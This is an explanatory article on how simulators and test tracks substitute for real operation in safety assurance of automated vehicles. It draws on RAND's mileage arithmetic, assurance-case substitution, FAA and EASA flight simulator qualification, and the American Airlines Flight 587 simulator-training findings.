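# Simulation and Test Tracks as Substitutes for Real Operation in the Assurance of Autonomous Systems

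## Why simulators and test tracks replace real operation, and what the argument assumes

Developers of autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, warehouse robots and automatic landing systems for airliners, have to show that a system is safe before they put it into service. Some of their evidence comes from real operation. Much of the rest comes from substitute environments (simulators, closed test tracks and staged settings) that stand in for real operating conditions. Assurance is the discipline of using this evidence, together with analysis of the design, to justify confidence that the system is safe enough to use.

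For road vehicles, the system under test is an automated driving system (ADS). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis within a specific operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions the developer designed the system for, such as roads, weather and hours of operation. A robotaxi's ODD might cover the surface streets of one city by day and night but exclude snow. A simulator test is only indirect evidence that the robotaxi is safe when deployed in that ODD, because the test directly measures its behavior in the simulator.

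### How many miles real testing would take

The most direct way to measure safety is to drive the system in real traffic and count what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, calculates how much driving that takes.

The simplest case is a fleet that has no fatal failures during the test. If the system has the same probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. If that chance is 5% and the fleet completes the n miles without a fatal failure, the tester can rule out a failure rate of F or higher with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − F)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F). For very small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/F. Equivalently, n miles without a fatal failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure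 rate at about 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US fatality rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as their benchmark. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, all of which must be free of fatalities. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The rate has changed little since. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026) estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, put the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, which would raise the requirement to about 294 million miles.

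These totals are minimums, and a single death during testing would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million under the version of the formula that allows for failures. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% means observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles. This difficulty applies only to rare and severe outcomes. For reported crashes of every kind, 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate, and the hundred cars could drive that far in a month.

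When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly RAND's minimum. But Waymo drove those miles as a ride-hailing service, after it had judged the cars fit for driverless operation on public streets, so the total could not have informed that judgement. Waymo describes the record as retrospective validation and assesses readiness through a separate safety case. Its published comparison also groups deaths with serious injuries, so it does not give the fatality count used in the formula.

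### Why a software change can reopen the question

The calculation treats all n miles as samples of one process, with the same car, software and mix of roads. A software update breaks that assumption, and how relevant the earlier miles are to the new version depends on what changed. A new layout for the passenger's screen leaves the driving evidence almost intact, while a retrained pedestrian detector affects nearly every decision to brake. If the new detector is better on average but worse at recognising people in wheelchairs, the miles that the old version drove safely past wheelchair users may not show that the new version is safe around them.

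*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, states that software changes "can require" renewed evidence. If every significant update restarted a count of 275 million miles, no test fleet could complete the miles as fast as engineers release updates. Under European law, manufacturers define an identification number for the ADS software that bears on the approval, so that an authority can tell which software it approved.

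Some statisticians and safety engineers object to calculating the required test driving as if the developer had no prior confidence in the vehicle. In a December 2025 post to the System Safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher describes work that revisits the RAND problem by asking how much safe driving adds to the confidence a developer already had. The post defends this as the more realistic question, since nobody would build a vehicle without first taking many precautions, and mentions later work on changes to the car or its use. It also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. Much of that initial confidence comes from simulators and test tracks, so this Bayesian approach reduces the driving required only to the extent that their results are credible.

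Car manufacturers already use substitute testing. They test curtain airbags in laboratories, for example, over a range of temperatures and impacts. Kalra and Paddock note that this works because the component is fairly simple and engineers can define and recreate its operating conditions. An ADS operates among other people, whose behaviour nobody can list in full. Kalra and Paddock still named simulation and scenario testing among the methods that would have to supplement road miles, but warned that uncertainty would remain. Simulators are attractive because they can repeat a rare and dangerous situation exactly and run thousands of variants in parallel, without exposing any road user to the failures that testers hope to find.

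### What is real and what is modelled

Engineers name most substitute environments after the part of the real system they put "in the loop". The loop is a cycle in which the system acts, its surroundings change and it receives new sensor data. The table gives the usual arrangement.

| Environment | What is real | What is modelled or staged |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | The onboard computer, sensors, vehicle motion, road and other road users |
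| Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical hardware, such as the control computer, running the software | Usually the sensor inputs, vehicle motion, road and other road users |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole vehicle, with its brakes, steering and tyres | Some or all of the surroundings, such as virtual traffic |
| Test track | The vehicle, its sensors, the road surface and the day's weather | The other road users, the road layout and the timing of events |

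The example of a pedestrian stepping into the road shows how these methods differ. In software-in-the-loop testing, the simulator generates a camera image of the pedestrian, the driving software issues a brake command, a vehicle model computes the car's position a fraction of a second later, and the simulator generates the next image from that position. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the same software on the car's own computer, which can expose a delay that didn't appear on a faster office machine. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car brakes on empty tarmac for a pedestrian who exists only in the data fed to its software, so the test uses real tyres and brakes but may not use the camera. On a test track, the camera records a physical object, typically a dummy on a moving platform, but the dummy doesn't reproduce human reactions such as hesitating at the kerb or looking up from a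 phone and jumping back.

The labels are only a rough guide, since one hardware-in-the-loop rig may include a physical camera and another may not. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore break a test set-up into six components and classify each as real or simulated: the scenario (road and weather), the other actors, perception, localisation (the estimate of the car's own position), actuation, and the control computer with its software. They also caution that testing on small-scale physical cars such as DonkeyCar and F1TENTH, which have real sensors, computers and motors, does not by itself show that a result transfers to a full-size vehicle.

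In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next, whereas in an open-loop test it processes a fixed recording that its outputs cannot change. Recordings provide real sensor data, but they can hide errors that accumulate. Suppose lane-keeping software steers slightly too far left in every frame. In an open-loop test, each error looks small because the next frame still shows the view from the middle of the lane, where the recording car was. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up until the car crosses the line and its sensors receive a view that the recording never contained. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which the two kinds of test gave different results about which inputs cause failures. For claims about braking or steering, rather than recognising objects, real images in an open-loop test can therefore be weaker evidence than synthetic images in a closed-loop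 test.

### The reality gap and its two errors

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. It can give a tester false confidence when the simulation is easier than reality and the system passes a test that it would fail on the road. It can also raise false alarms, when the system fails in the simulator but would have coped in reality.

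A simulator can give false confidence if its tyre model overestimates grip. For example, a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h brakes for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. The tyre model allows a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, so the car stops after about 12 metres. The real road is wet and allows only 5 metres per second squared, so the car would need 19 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. The software makes the same decision at the same moment in both cases, and only the difference in grip changes the result.

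A simulator can produce false alarms. If it draws pedestrians with flat, oddly lit clothing, a detector trained on photographs of real people might not recognise them, and the simulated car would run them over. Engineers may then spend weeks on a detection fault that no real pedestrian would trigger.

False confidence is more dangerous than a false alarm and harder to notice. When a simulation ends in a collision, somebody investigates, tries to reproduce it, and may discover that the simulator was at fault. Simulated passes are usually not investigated. A team that takes only its simulated failures to the track will learn how often the simulator raises false alarms, but almost nothing about how often it gives false confidence.

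Visual realism is a poor guide to either error. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera image with a similar simulated one and mark differences in the general appearance, the vehicle model, the lane markings and the road users. They say the effect of these differences on driving behaviour and test verdicts needs separate investigation. A crude-looking simulator with an accurate tyre model might predict stopping distance correctly, while a photorealistic one with the wrong friction would not. Fidelity, in the technical sense, is accuracy in chosen properties, and testers have to choose those properties according to what they want to find out.

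### The substitution step

An assurance case is a document that sets out such conclusions and the reasons for them so that others can check both. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes its purpose as providing justifiable confidence in the truth of a claim about a critical property such as safety. One way to write a case is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), in which developers make claims about the system and support them with arguments and evidence (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, *The future of goal-based assurance cases*). An outline of the method by SRI International, a Californian research institute, describes the argument as a tree. At each step, developers support a higher claim (the parent claim) with at least one lower claim (a subclaim). Most steps also need a side-claim, a condition that must be true for the step to be valid. If the subclaims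 and the side-claim are all true, the parent claim should follow by deduction. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives five standard steps from the structure of real cases: making a vague claim precise (concretion), dividing a claim into parts (decomposition), computing one value from others (calculation), attaching evidence to the claim it directly supports (evidence incorporation), and supporting a claim about one thing with a claim about another (substitution).

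Every use of a simulator or a track to support a statement about deployment contains a substitution. In its simplest form it has three lines:

- Parent claim: the car brakes for pedestrians on these roads.
- Subclaim: the car brakes for pedestrians in the simulator.
- Side-claim: for braking for pedestrians, the simulator is sufficiently similar to these roads.

The simulator's test logs support the subclaim, but no number of them can support the side-claim. In the wet-road example, the subclaim is true and the parent claim is false, and ten thousand more runs with the same tyre model would not change that. Evidence for the side-claim must at some point come from real-world measurements.

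"Sufficiently similar" also needs a definition that is independent of the conclusion. If it means only that the car will do on the road what it did in the simulator, the side-claim repeats the conclusion and the argument is circular. A usable definition refers to things a tester can measure separately. It could require, for example, that simulated stopping distances be within half a metre of measured ones at the relevant speeds and on the relevant surfaces, or that the detector pick out real and simulated pedestrians at about the same range. A full argument that simulator results carry over to the road needs several more side-claims, such as that the software in the simulator is the version installed in the car.

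Published research offers less of this evidence than the number of studies suggests. In the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 94% of the 235 studies report some procedure for measuring the gap or validating a remedy, but only 61 report metrics from more than one of four families: sensor and perception correspondence, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study can therefore show that its synthetic images resemble camera images more closely than before without showing whether the car brakes in the same cases with both kinds of image. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that even measurements from several families do not establish that a particular discrepancy changes test verdicts.

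### What the result is for

How closely a test must resemble real operation depends on what the tester wants from the result. Finding faults requires the least similarity. An engineer looking for ways to make the car fail can use a fairly crude simulator, because someone can check each failure by reading the code or repeating the case on a track. The test cases need not resemble ordinary traffic, and false alarms only waste time. But finding no faults in a crude simulator doesn't provide assurance, because the simulator may be unable to trigger faults that the car has.

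Checking a requirement places stricter demands on the simulator. Suppose a car travelling on dry asphalt at any speed up to 50 km/h must stop for an adult who steps out 20 metres ahead. A pass now counts as evidence that the car meets the requirement, so a false pass matters as much as a false failure. The simulator has to be accurate over the whole range that the requirement covers, especially near the boundary between stopping in time and failing to, where a small error in friction or delay can reverse the result. It does not have to model snow accurately. The test also does not measure how often adults step out 20 metres ahead of a car.

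That frequency is needed to estimate operational risk, which is what RAND's mileage figures concern. The failure rate per mile is a sum over situations: how often each occurs per mile, multiplied by the probability that the system fails in it. The estimate can be wrong because a situation is missing from the list, which is the problem of scenario coverage, or because the simulated failure probability is wrong. When failures are rare, even a very small error in that probability can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at close range once in 100,000 miles and the car fails in one simulated run in 10,000. The estimate is then one failure per billion miles. Suppose also that one real encounter in 1,000 involves something the simulator lacks, such as low sun on wet tarmac, and that the car always fails then. The true rate is about eleven times the estimate, or one failure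 per 91 million miles.

Comparing the simulator with reality would not easily expose such an error. Suppose a developer chose 300 encounters at random from real traffic, ran each one both in the simulator and in reality, and found that the verdicts always matched. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the rate of disagreement would be about 1%, ten times the rate that spoiled the estimate. If a count of matching verdicts is the only evidence for the side-claim, the arithmetic that made road testing impractical also applies to it.

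Developers can learn more from a braking test if they record the stopping distance as well as whether the vehicle passed. A few dozen measured distances, together with the physics of friction, can constrain a tyre model across a range of speeds. Within that validated range, the simulator can replace many real stops. The physics of friction does not similarly constrain predictions of how a pedestrian will behave or how a neural network will interpret an unfamiliar image.

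## How flight simulators are qualified to replace training in the aircraft

Airlines train pilots for a new aircraft type largely in simulators, and regulators give that training the same legal credit as training in the air. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has allowed this since 1980, under detailed conditions. As in the braking example, the substitution depends on a side-claim. A pilot who has handled an engine failure in the simulator can be trusted to handle one in the aircraft only if the simulator behaves enough like the aircraft in that manoeuvre. Most of the FAA's qualification rules explain how to produce evidence for this side-claim.

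### What the 1980 rule allowed

Before 1980, US airlines could use simulators to supplement training in the aircraft but not to replace it completely. An earlier amendment let captains perform parts of their proficiency check in a simulator with a visual display, provided that they also made two landings in an aeroplane of the same type (FAA, 1996). In July 1980 the FAA added Appendix H to Part 121, its regulations for airlines. Under Appendix H, airlines could use simulators for up to 100% of required training, testing and checking, depending on the simulator's qualification level (FAA, 2006).

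To justify this change in the 1980 rule, the FAA cited the success of an existing programme for approving landing manoeuvres in simulators, operational studies with the industry and a review of the latest technology. A later FAA rule notes that no "advanced simulators" existed when the agency adopted Appendix H, so the plan's three phases gave manufacturers a published target. FAA's *AC 121-14C* (1980), a circular issued that August, listed five levels of simulator and offered more training credit for the more sophisticated ones.

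Airlines had strong reasons to want the credit. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *International Standards Summary* explains that simulators let pilots practise manoeuvres that would be undesirable on a training flight and let airlines keep more aircraft in service. Several other aviation authorities, most notably Britain's, followed the American plan over the next decade.

Under the FAA's *Appendix H to Part 121*, a pilot can complete almost all flight training and checking in the best simulators, which the FAA now calls Level D. The exceptions are some training in a parked aircraft, a check on an airline route, and a period of operating experience under supervision. A pilot may therefore fly the real type for the first time on an airline service, beside a supervising pilot. The FAA also requires a course of at least four hours to ease the move from simulator to airline flying. In this course,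 the crew flies two representative segments of the airline's routes in the simulator, one entirely normal and one with faults or emergencies.

### Flight-test data and the Qualification Test Guide

In 2006 the FAA gathered its simulator standards into a new Part 60. An airline, flight school or training centre acts as the simulator's sponsor and is legally responsible for it. The sponsor starts with a package of validation data about the real aircraft. FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016) requires this package to include the manufacturer's flight-test data and any later data that reflect changes relevant to training. The sponsor may add flight-test data from another source if that source followed a proper test plan. The FAA can accept predictions or engineering simulations for particular purposes, and can require more flight tests if the package does not support the qualification.

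The sponsor then runs a set of objective tests. Each one recreates a recorded manoeuvre in the simulator and checks whether the result matches the aircraft data within a published tolerance. The sponsor collects the comparisons in the Qualification Test Guide. The tolerances fill a table of more than forty pages in the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016). For an engine failure during take-off, the simulator must stay within 3 knots of the aircraft's recorded airspeed, 1.5 degrees of its pitch, 6 metres of its height and 3 degrees of its heading, from brake release to a height of at least 61 metres.

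The minimum-radius turn is one of the simplest tests. The aircraft taxis in its tightest steady turn, normally without brakes and with only enough thrust to keep turning, while instruments record the paths of the nose and main wheels. The simulated turn must match to within 0.9 metres or 20% of the aircraft's turn radius. If the recorded radius is 20 metres, the fixed tolerance accepts a simulated radius between 19.1 and 20.9 metres, while the percentage accepts one between 16 and 24 metres. The percentage tolerance is wider for every radius above 4.5 metres. The FAA specifies the smaller of two tolerances for stopping distances in several tests, but not for the turn, which implies that meeting the wider one is enough.

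A simulated aircraft that needs 23 metres for a turn the real aircraft makes in 20 would therefore pass. That may be accurate enough to teach a pilot how a long aircraft swings through a corner, because the pilot will look out of the window and correct the turn. But it would be nearly worthless as evidence that an automatic taxiing system can keep the wheels on the pavement with a metre to spare. The FAA chose a tolerance that suits pilot training, and another use of the same simulator would need its own tolerance.

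Dynamic tests compare the simulated aircraft's motion over time with the real aircraft's. For every level of simulator, the FAA requires a cruise test of the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which a disturbed aircraft dips, gains speed, climbs, loses speed and dips again. The test must cover three full cycles, or fewer if that is enough to measure how long the swings take to halve or double in size. The simulated period must be within 10% of the real one. For damping, either the halving or doubling time must be within 10%, or the damping ratio must be within 0.02. The damping ratio describes how quickly an oscillation dies away relative to its period. It is zero if the oscillation never dies away and one if the aircraft returns to steady flight without oscillating.

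Suppose the aircraft's phugoid has a period P of 60 seconds and its swings halve in a time T of 120 seconds. The simulated period must then be between 54 and 66 seconds. The first measure of damping requires a halving time between 108 and 132 seconds. For light damping, the damping ratio ζ is approximately P × ln(2) / (2πT), or 0.055 here, so the second measure accepts any ratio between 0.035 and 0.075. If the simulated period is exactly right, that range corresponds to halving times from about 188 down to 88 seconds. The second measure is much more lenient for this aircraft, and a simulator whose swings take 50% longer to halve could pass. This error would matter little for most training, because a pilot would normally damp out such a slow motion with small corrections. It would matter more in a test of how the aircraft behaves without those corrections.

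Some entries in the table rely on substitutes for direct measurement of the real event. For stopping on wet or icy runways, the FAA accepts engineering data that combine a stopping distance measured on a dry runway with the calculated effect of poorer grip. For a sudden engine failure just after take-off, the manufacturer may record the reference data at a safe altitude, away from the aerodynamic effect of the ground, because the real event would endanger the test crew. The standard for motion is looser still, because the simulator's manufacturer specifies the tolerance for how faithfully the motion system reproduces the cues a pilot would feel.

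### What pilots judge, and what the FAA approves

The FAA also requires a subjective evaluation, because a simulator could pass every objective test and still handle wrongly between the tested conditions. One or more pilots qualified on the aircraft must fly all the tasks listed for the simulator's level and confirm that its performance and handling represent the aircraft within the normal operating envelope. The sponsor must note any exceptions and give the FAA the pilots' names on request. The sponsor must also confirm that the simulated systems work like the real ones and that the cockpit has the right layout. FAA staff then run their own objective and subjective tests.

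The pilots vouch for the simulator only "within the normal operating envelope", and the standards did not cover fully stalled flight until the FAA extended them in 2016.

If the simulator passes, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification. It identifies the aircraft model and configuration, including the engines and instruments, and gives the simulator's level. It also covers a defined set of training tasks, except any the sponsor has excluded. An airline that wants credit for a further task has to submit new test material, have a pilot evaluate the areas not yet covered and pass any additional evaluation the FAA requires. The completed test guide becomes the Master Qualification Test Guide, the baseline for later checks.

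The levels run from A to D. The table shows some of the differences in the FAA's 2016 standards.

| Requirement | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum response delay | 300 ms after a control movement | 300 ms after a control movement | 100 ms for motion and instruments and 120 ms for the outside view, counted from the aircraft's own response | Same as Level C |
| Outside view | 45° wide, 30° high for each pilot | Same as Level A | 176° wide, 36° high for each pilot | Same as Level C |
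| Match to the aircraft in a minimum-radius turn and a normal landing | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Match in stopping distance on wet and icy runways | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Match to recorded cockpit sound | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

The training credit broadly follows these differences. Appendix H gives no credit for Level A simulators, which do not have to match a recorded landing. Level B simulators, which do, can count towards night take-offs and landings. Level C credit depends partly on who is being trained. According to an FAA legal interpretation, for example, a commercial pilot who lacks the flight experience required for an airline transport certificate may not train exclusively in a Level C simulator and must perform certain manoeuvres in an aeroplane. The same simulator can replace the aircraft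 for a more experienced pilot. The approval therefore covers a combination of device, task and trainee, which is narrower than a finding that the simulator is realistic.

However good the simulator, the FAA credits Level C and D training only if the airline conducts it within an approved programme, with highly qualified instructors and check pilots.

### How a simulator keeps or loses its qualification

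A simulator's qualification lapses unless the sponsor maintains it. Each year the sponsor must rerun all the appropriate objective tests, and someone must complete a functional check within the 24 hours before any use. FAA evaluators return at intervals that the agency sets for each simulator. Instructors log every fault they find, and the sponsor normally has 30 days to repair a missing or broken component. Until then, nobody may use the simulator for tasks that need that component, though training in other tasks can continue. For instance, if the display for the right-hand engine fails, an instructor would have to drop the exercises that depend on it.

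If a change to the simulator's hardware or software affects its flight dynamics, performance or handling, the sponsor must notify the FAA and wait 21 days before using the modified simulator, unless the agency approves it sooner. The FAA may require a partial or complete re-evaluation. The sponsor then updates any affected results in the master test guide. The sponsor must also report any new data about the aircraft, so that the simulator can be compared with current data.

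Events that automatically cancel a simulator's qualification include missing the required inspections, failing to replace a lost master test guide within 30 days, and moving the simulator to another location, "regardless of distance". Even a short move could disturb the alignment of a projector or motion platform without visible damage. The sponsor gets the qualification back by passing an evaluation, or when the FAA decides that none is necessary. If FAA staff instead find that a simulator no longer meets its standard, the sponsor can contest the finding, but the agency can withdraw approval immediately in an emergency.

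These checks mostly establish that the simulator still meets its original standard, which may be old. A simulator qualified before 31 May 2016 generally keeps the tests under which the FAA first evaluated it. The agency can override this with a directive when safety requires a modification. Without a directive, a simulator can pass every year despite a flaw in the baseline it is checked against.

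Airlines need trained pilots for a new aircraft type before the manufacturer has finished collecting data, so the FAA can grant a simulator an interim qualification based on predicted data that the manufacturer has validated with a limited set of flight tests. This qualification normally expires after two years, and the sponsor must apply again using the final data.

### Europe's move from levels to individual features

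European regulators are replacing the single level with a more detailed description of each device. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed the change in *Update of the flight simulation training device requirements* (2025), and the European Commission adopted it in April 2026. EASA released the new framework in July 2026, according to *EASA Overhauls Flight Training Simulation Rules* (Lynch, 2026). The framework will apply from 30 April 2028.

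The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026) introduces a "capability signature" that rates 14 features of a simulator separately. They include the cockpit layout, control forces, sound, motion, visual cues and weather, as well as handling, which is split into on the ground, close to it and well above it. Each feature receives one of four ratings: none, generic, representative or specific. The equivalent of a Level D aeroplane simulator is "specific" on all 14. Level C is the same except for sound, vibration and visual cues, where "representative" is enough.

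The signature lets a training provider choose a simulator for each task. The provider works out the minimum rating that the task needs on every feature, then picks a device that meets them all. EASA gives the example of a cockpit built from touchscreens, which can earn the top rating for the operation of the flight control systems but not for control forces and hardware, because a screen does not reproduce the resistance of a lever. Pilots could use it to learn which controls to set and in what order, and practise the feel of the controls elsewhere. Under the existing system, training for an aircraft type that needs more than one pilot includes at least 32 hours in simulators, 16 of them in a full flight simulator. Courses designed around the new signatures may spend fewer than 16 hours in a device of that standard.

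This relaxation depends on the minimum ratings being right. During the consultation, many organisations asked EASA why they should trust the process used to set them. EASA replied that training experts had first analysed each task independently, then compared their results and discussed the conflicts. The agency reviewed the outcome and tried the course-design principles with training organisations and airlines. This is a structured use of expert judgement, but EASA's account does not include an experiment in which pilots trained in simulators with different ratings and then flew the same task in an aircraft. Measurements can show that a simulator's handling deserves the rating "representative", but experts still decide whether that rating is good enough for a particular task.

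After complaints about the cost of repeated checks, EASA proposed spreading the functional and subjective tests over 24 months. Simulator operators had argued that the existing cycle, with four evaluation flights over 12 months, added little value. But EASA also proposed that authorities examine the type of validation data behind each simulator, since the data strongly influence the rating. Existing simulators can keep their old levels, and EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)* describes the task-by-task method as optional.

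### How well the precedent fits automated vehicles

Flight simulator qualification is a good model for structuring a transfer claim. It defines similarity through measurements of the real aircraft, taken independently of the pilot being assessed, so the argument is not circular. Each approval covers only listed tasks and one aircraft configuration, and it lapses without up-to-date evidence. For a driving simulator, a regulator could similarly require recorded braking and steering manoeuvres from the real car, tolerances fixed in advance, a list of the claims that the simulator may support, and new comparisons after any change that affects those claims.

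Flight simulator qualification is most useful as a precedent for modelling vehicle dynamics and offers much less guidance on simulated road users and camera images. A flight simulator models the aircraft for a real pilot, and the manufacturer has already measured that aircraft in flight and can supply the data. When a developer tests an ADS in simulation, the driving software is real and the simulator mostly has to model the world around the car, including pedestrians, for whom no manufacturer can supply equivalent data.

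A flight simulator also does not have to show that the aircraft is airworthy, because the aircraft is certified separately, with its own tests. If the simulator misrepresents a manoeuvre, an airline may train its pilots badly, which can be fatal, but the evidence for the aircraft's structure and engines is unaffected. A developer of automated vehicles, however, may use simulation to assess the automated driver, which is the new part of the vehicle. An error in the simulator then weakens the main evidence that the vehicle is safe.

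A human trainee can also make up for some of a simulator's defects. A pilot who learned to taxi in a simulator with a slightly wrong turning radius will notice the difference in the aircraft and adjust. The FAA relies on this to some extent, since it gives experienced pilots more credit in a Level C simulator and requires supervised flying even after Level D training. Driving software can correct for some differences through feedback, for example by braking harder when the car slows less than expected. But if its detector fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun, it has no general understanding of the scene that would let it notice the mistake. Human adaptability does not make every simulator inaccuracy harmless, because pilots can also learn a wrong response in the simulator and repeat it in the air.

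Pilots also help qualify a simulator by comparing it with the aircraft and reporting when something feels wrong, even if no objective test covers it. Driving software gives its developers no such reports. The closest substitute is to run the software on matched real and simulated inputs and compare its internal estimates and decisions, but this finds differences only in the cases that developers have matched.

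The list of tasks is shorter in aviation, too. Airline pilots follow set procedures, and training authorities can name the manoeuvres a pilot must master, such as a crosswind landing or a climb with one engine stopped. Most have a counterpart in the table of objective tests. A robotaxi's encounters with other road users are harder to divide into distinct tasks. Approving a simulator for "pedestrians crossing" would cover both an adult at a marked crossing and a child chasing a ball between parked vans, although test results for one may be weak evidence for the other. A regulator could divide the task further, but each division would add paired tests.

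Even in aviation, the published rules document the fidelity of simulators better than the safety of the pilots trained in them. While the FAA was drafting Part 60, one commenter asked for statistics proving that simulator training had reduced accidents. The FAA offered none, replying that the rule only set requirements for qualifying simulators and did not require anyone to use one. By then, most major US airlines had done most or all of their training and checking in simulators for years. That experience is evidence that the substitution is workable, but it does not isolate the simulators' contribution to safety, because aircraft, procedures and air traffic control changed over the same period. A developer who cites this precedent can point to a mature way of measuring a simulator against reality, but would still need separate evidence that passing such tests predicts safe driving.

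## When flight simulators left out what mattered

People can draw false conclusions even from a simulator that has passed all its qualification tests. They may fly it in conditions where nobody has checked the model, or run a scenario that differs from real flight in an important way. Two accident investigations and an overhaul of the FAA's rules document both problems.

### Flight 587 and the disabled controls

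On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, lost its vertical stabilizer (the tail fin that carries the rudder) soon after taking off from New York and crashed into a residential part of Queens. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the failure to the first officer's use of the rudder pedals. According to its report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), he pushed them fully one way and then the other for about 6.5 seconds, until the load on the fin was about twice the maximum expected in service. Certification required the fin to withstand only 1.5 times that maximum, so it was stronger than it had to be.

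The aircraft had just met the wake of a jet ahead. The wake alone would have rolled it about 10 degrees further into a left turn, and the first officer could have corrected that with an ordinary movement of the control wheel. The NTSB therefore asked why he had reacted so strongly. One possible influence it examined was a simulator exercise in American's training programme for upsets, which are extreme pitch or bank angles that airline pilots rarely encounter. He had taken this simulator training four times.

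In the exercise, the instructor told the pilot that the aircraft was following a heavy jet, gave the usual warning about its wake, and then pressed a button. The simulated A300 rolled about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. To make it roll that far, American had programmed the simulator to ignore the pilot's wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. Control then returned over 1.3 seconds, while the aircraft's momentum kept it rolling. Pilots did not know that the simulator had been ignoring their inputs, and instructors urged them to react quickly.

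American wanted pilots to practise recovering from a 90-degree bank, so its simulator exercise disabled the controls to get them into one. This also changed what pilots could learn about the effects of their inputs. In December 2002, six pilots from the investigation flew the exercise. On their first attempt, with no prescribed input, three of them stopped the roll before 90 degrees. They then flew it with prescribed inputs, ranging from partial wheel and no rudder to full wheel and full rudder, and the average maximum bank stayed between 104 and 107 degrees. Pilots of large airliners who reported wake encounters between 1988 and 1999 usually estimated the bank at 30 degrees or less, and never at more than 60. But a pilot who flew the exercise could reasonably conclude that a wake could throw an A300 on its side and that full rudder did no harm.

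The real aircraft responds very differently to full rudder. The nose swings first, so the aircraft flies partly sideways, and this sideslip then rolls it after a delay, sometimes violently. A pilot who expects little response may blame the wake for the roll and push the opposite pedal, and repeated reversals increase the sideslip. The NTSB thought the first officer had probably misread the motion this way. If he had stopped pushing at any point before the fin broke, the aircraft's natural stability would have straightened it.

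The NTSB concluded that the exercise "could have caused" the pilot to exaggerate the danger of wakes and to learn control strategies that would have surprising results in flight. Trainers call this negative training, which leaves a pilot performing worse than he would have without it.

The evidence about this pilot is weaker than the evidence about the exercise. A captain recalled him making rapid, full rudder inputs after a wake encounter in a Boeing 727 in 1997, and defending them as what American's programme had taught. He had attended its classroom course that March but did not fly the simulator sessions until November, so the habit may predate them. The classroom course also encouraged some use of rudder to control roll. The A300-600's design contributed too. At 240 knots, its pedals reached their stops after about 30% of the travel available on the ground, and they needed less force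 than those of any other airliner the NTSB compared. The board listed the rudder design ahead of elements of the training as contributing factors. Its staff had put the training first, and the NTSB records that two members voted against reversing the order.

The main fault in the exercise was the choice of situation. Pilots would have learned the same wrong lesson with a perfect aerodynamic model, because the programming disconnected them from the model during the crucial seconds. The simulator also had an important inaccuracy, which was that its rudder pedals moved too far. At 240 knots, the real pedals should move no more than 7.9 degrees, but the pilots in the 2002 trials moved the simulated ones between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees. Investigators attributed the mismatch to software that made the simulated rudder cables too stretchy.

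There was a dispute over whether American had also used the simulator outside its valid range. The airline's manager of simulation engineering testified that the rolling manoeuvres stayed within valid data. Airbus's chief test pilot had written in 1997 that simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles", and one of American's managers had warned that year of a false sense of confidence. The FAA could not settle the question because manufacturers had supplied no flight-test data for such extreme attitudes and the agency set no aerodynamic limits on a simulator's use. The agency had done its annual evaluation of American's A300 simulator about nine weeks before the accident.

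### Stall training beyond the tested range

A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep, so that the airflow separates and lift falls. Pilots recover by first reducing that angle. In 2010, Congress ordered airlines to train their pilots in stalls and upsets, and the FAA later required them to do it in simulators. But the FAA determined that many existing simulators might not represent the aircraft adequately in these manoeuvres. It had required some stall tests of simulators since 1980, but these mostly checked the stall speed and did little to check how the simulated aircraft handled beyond the stall warning.

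The FAA's 2016 rule requires the model to cover at least 10 degrees past the angle of attack at which the aircraft stalls. New simulators used for full-stall training must also pass objective tests in more conditions, including turning flight and high-altitude cruise, and tests of buffet, the shaking caused by the separated airflow. The FAA also added a test for aircraft with a stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward to prevent or end a stall. The simulated force must be within 10% or 5 pounds of the reference value.

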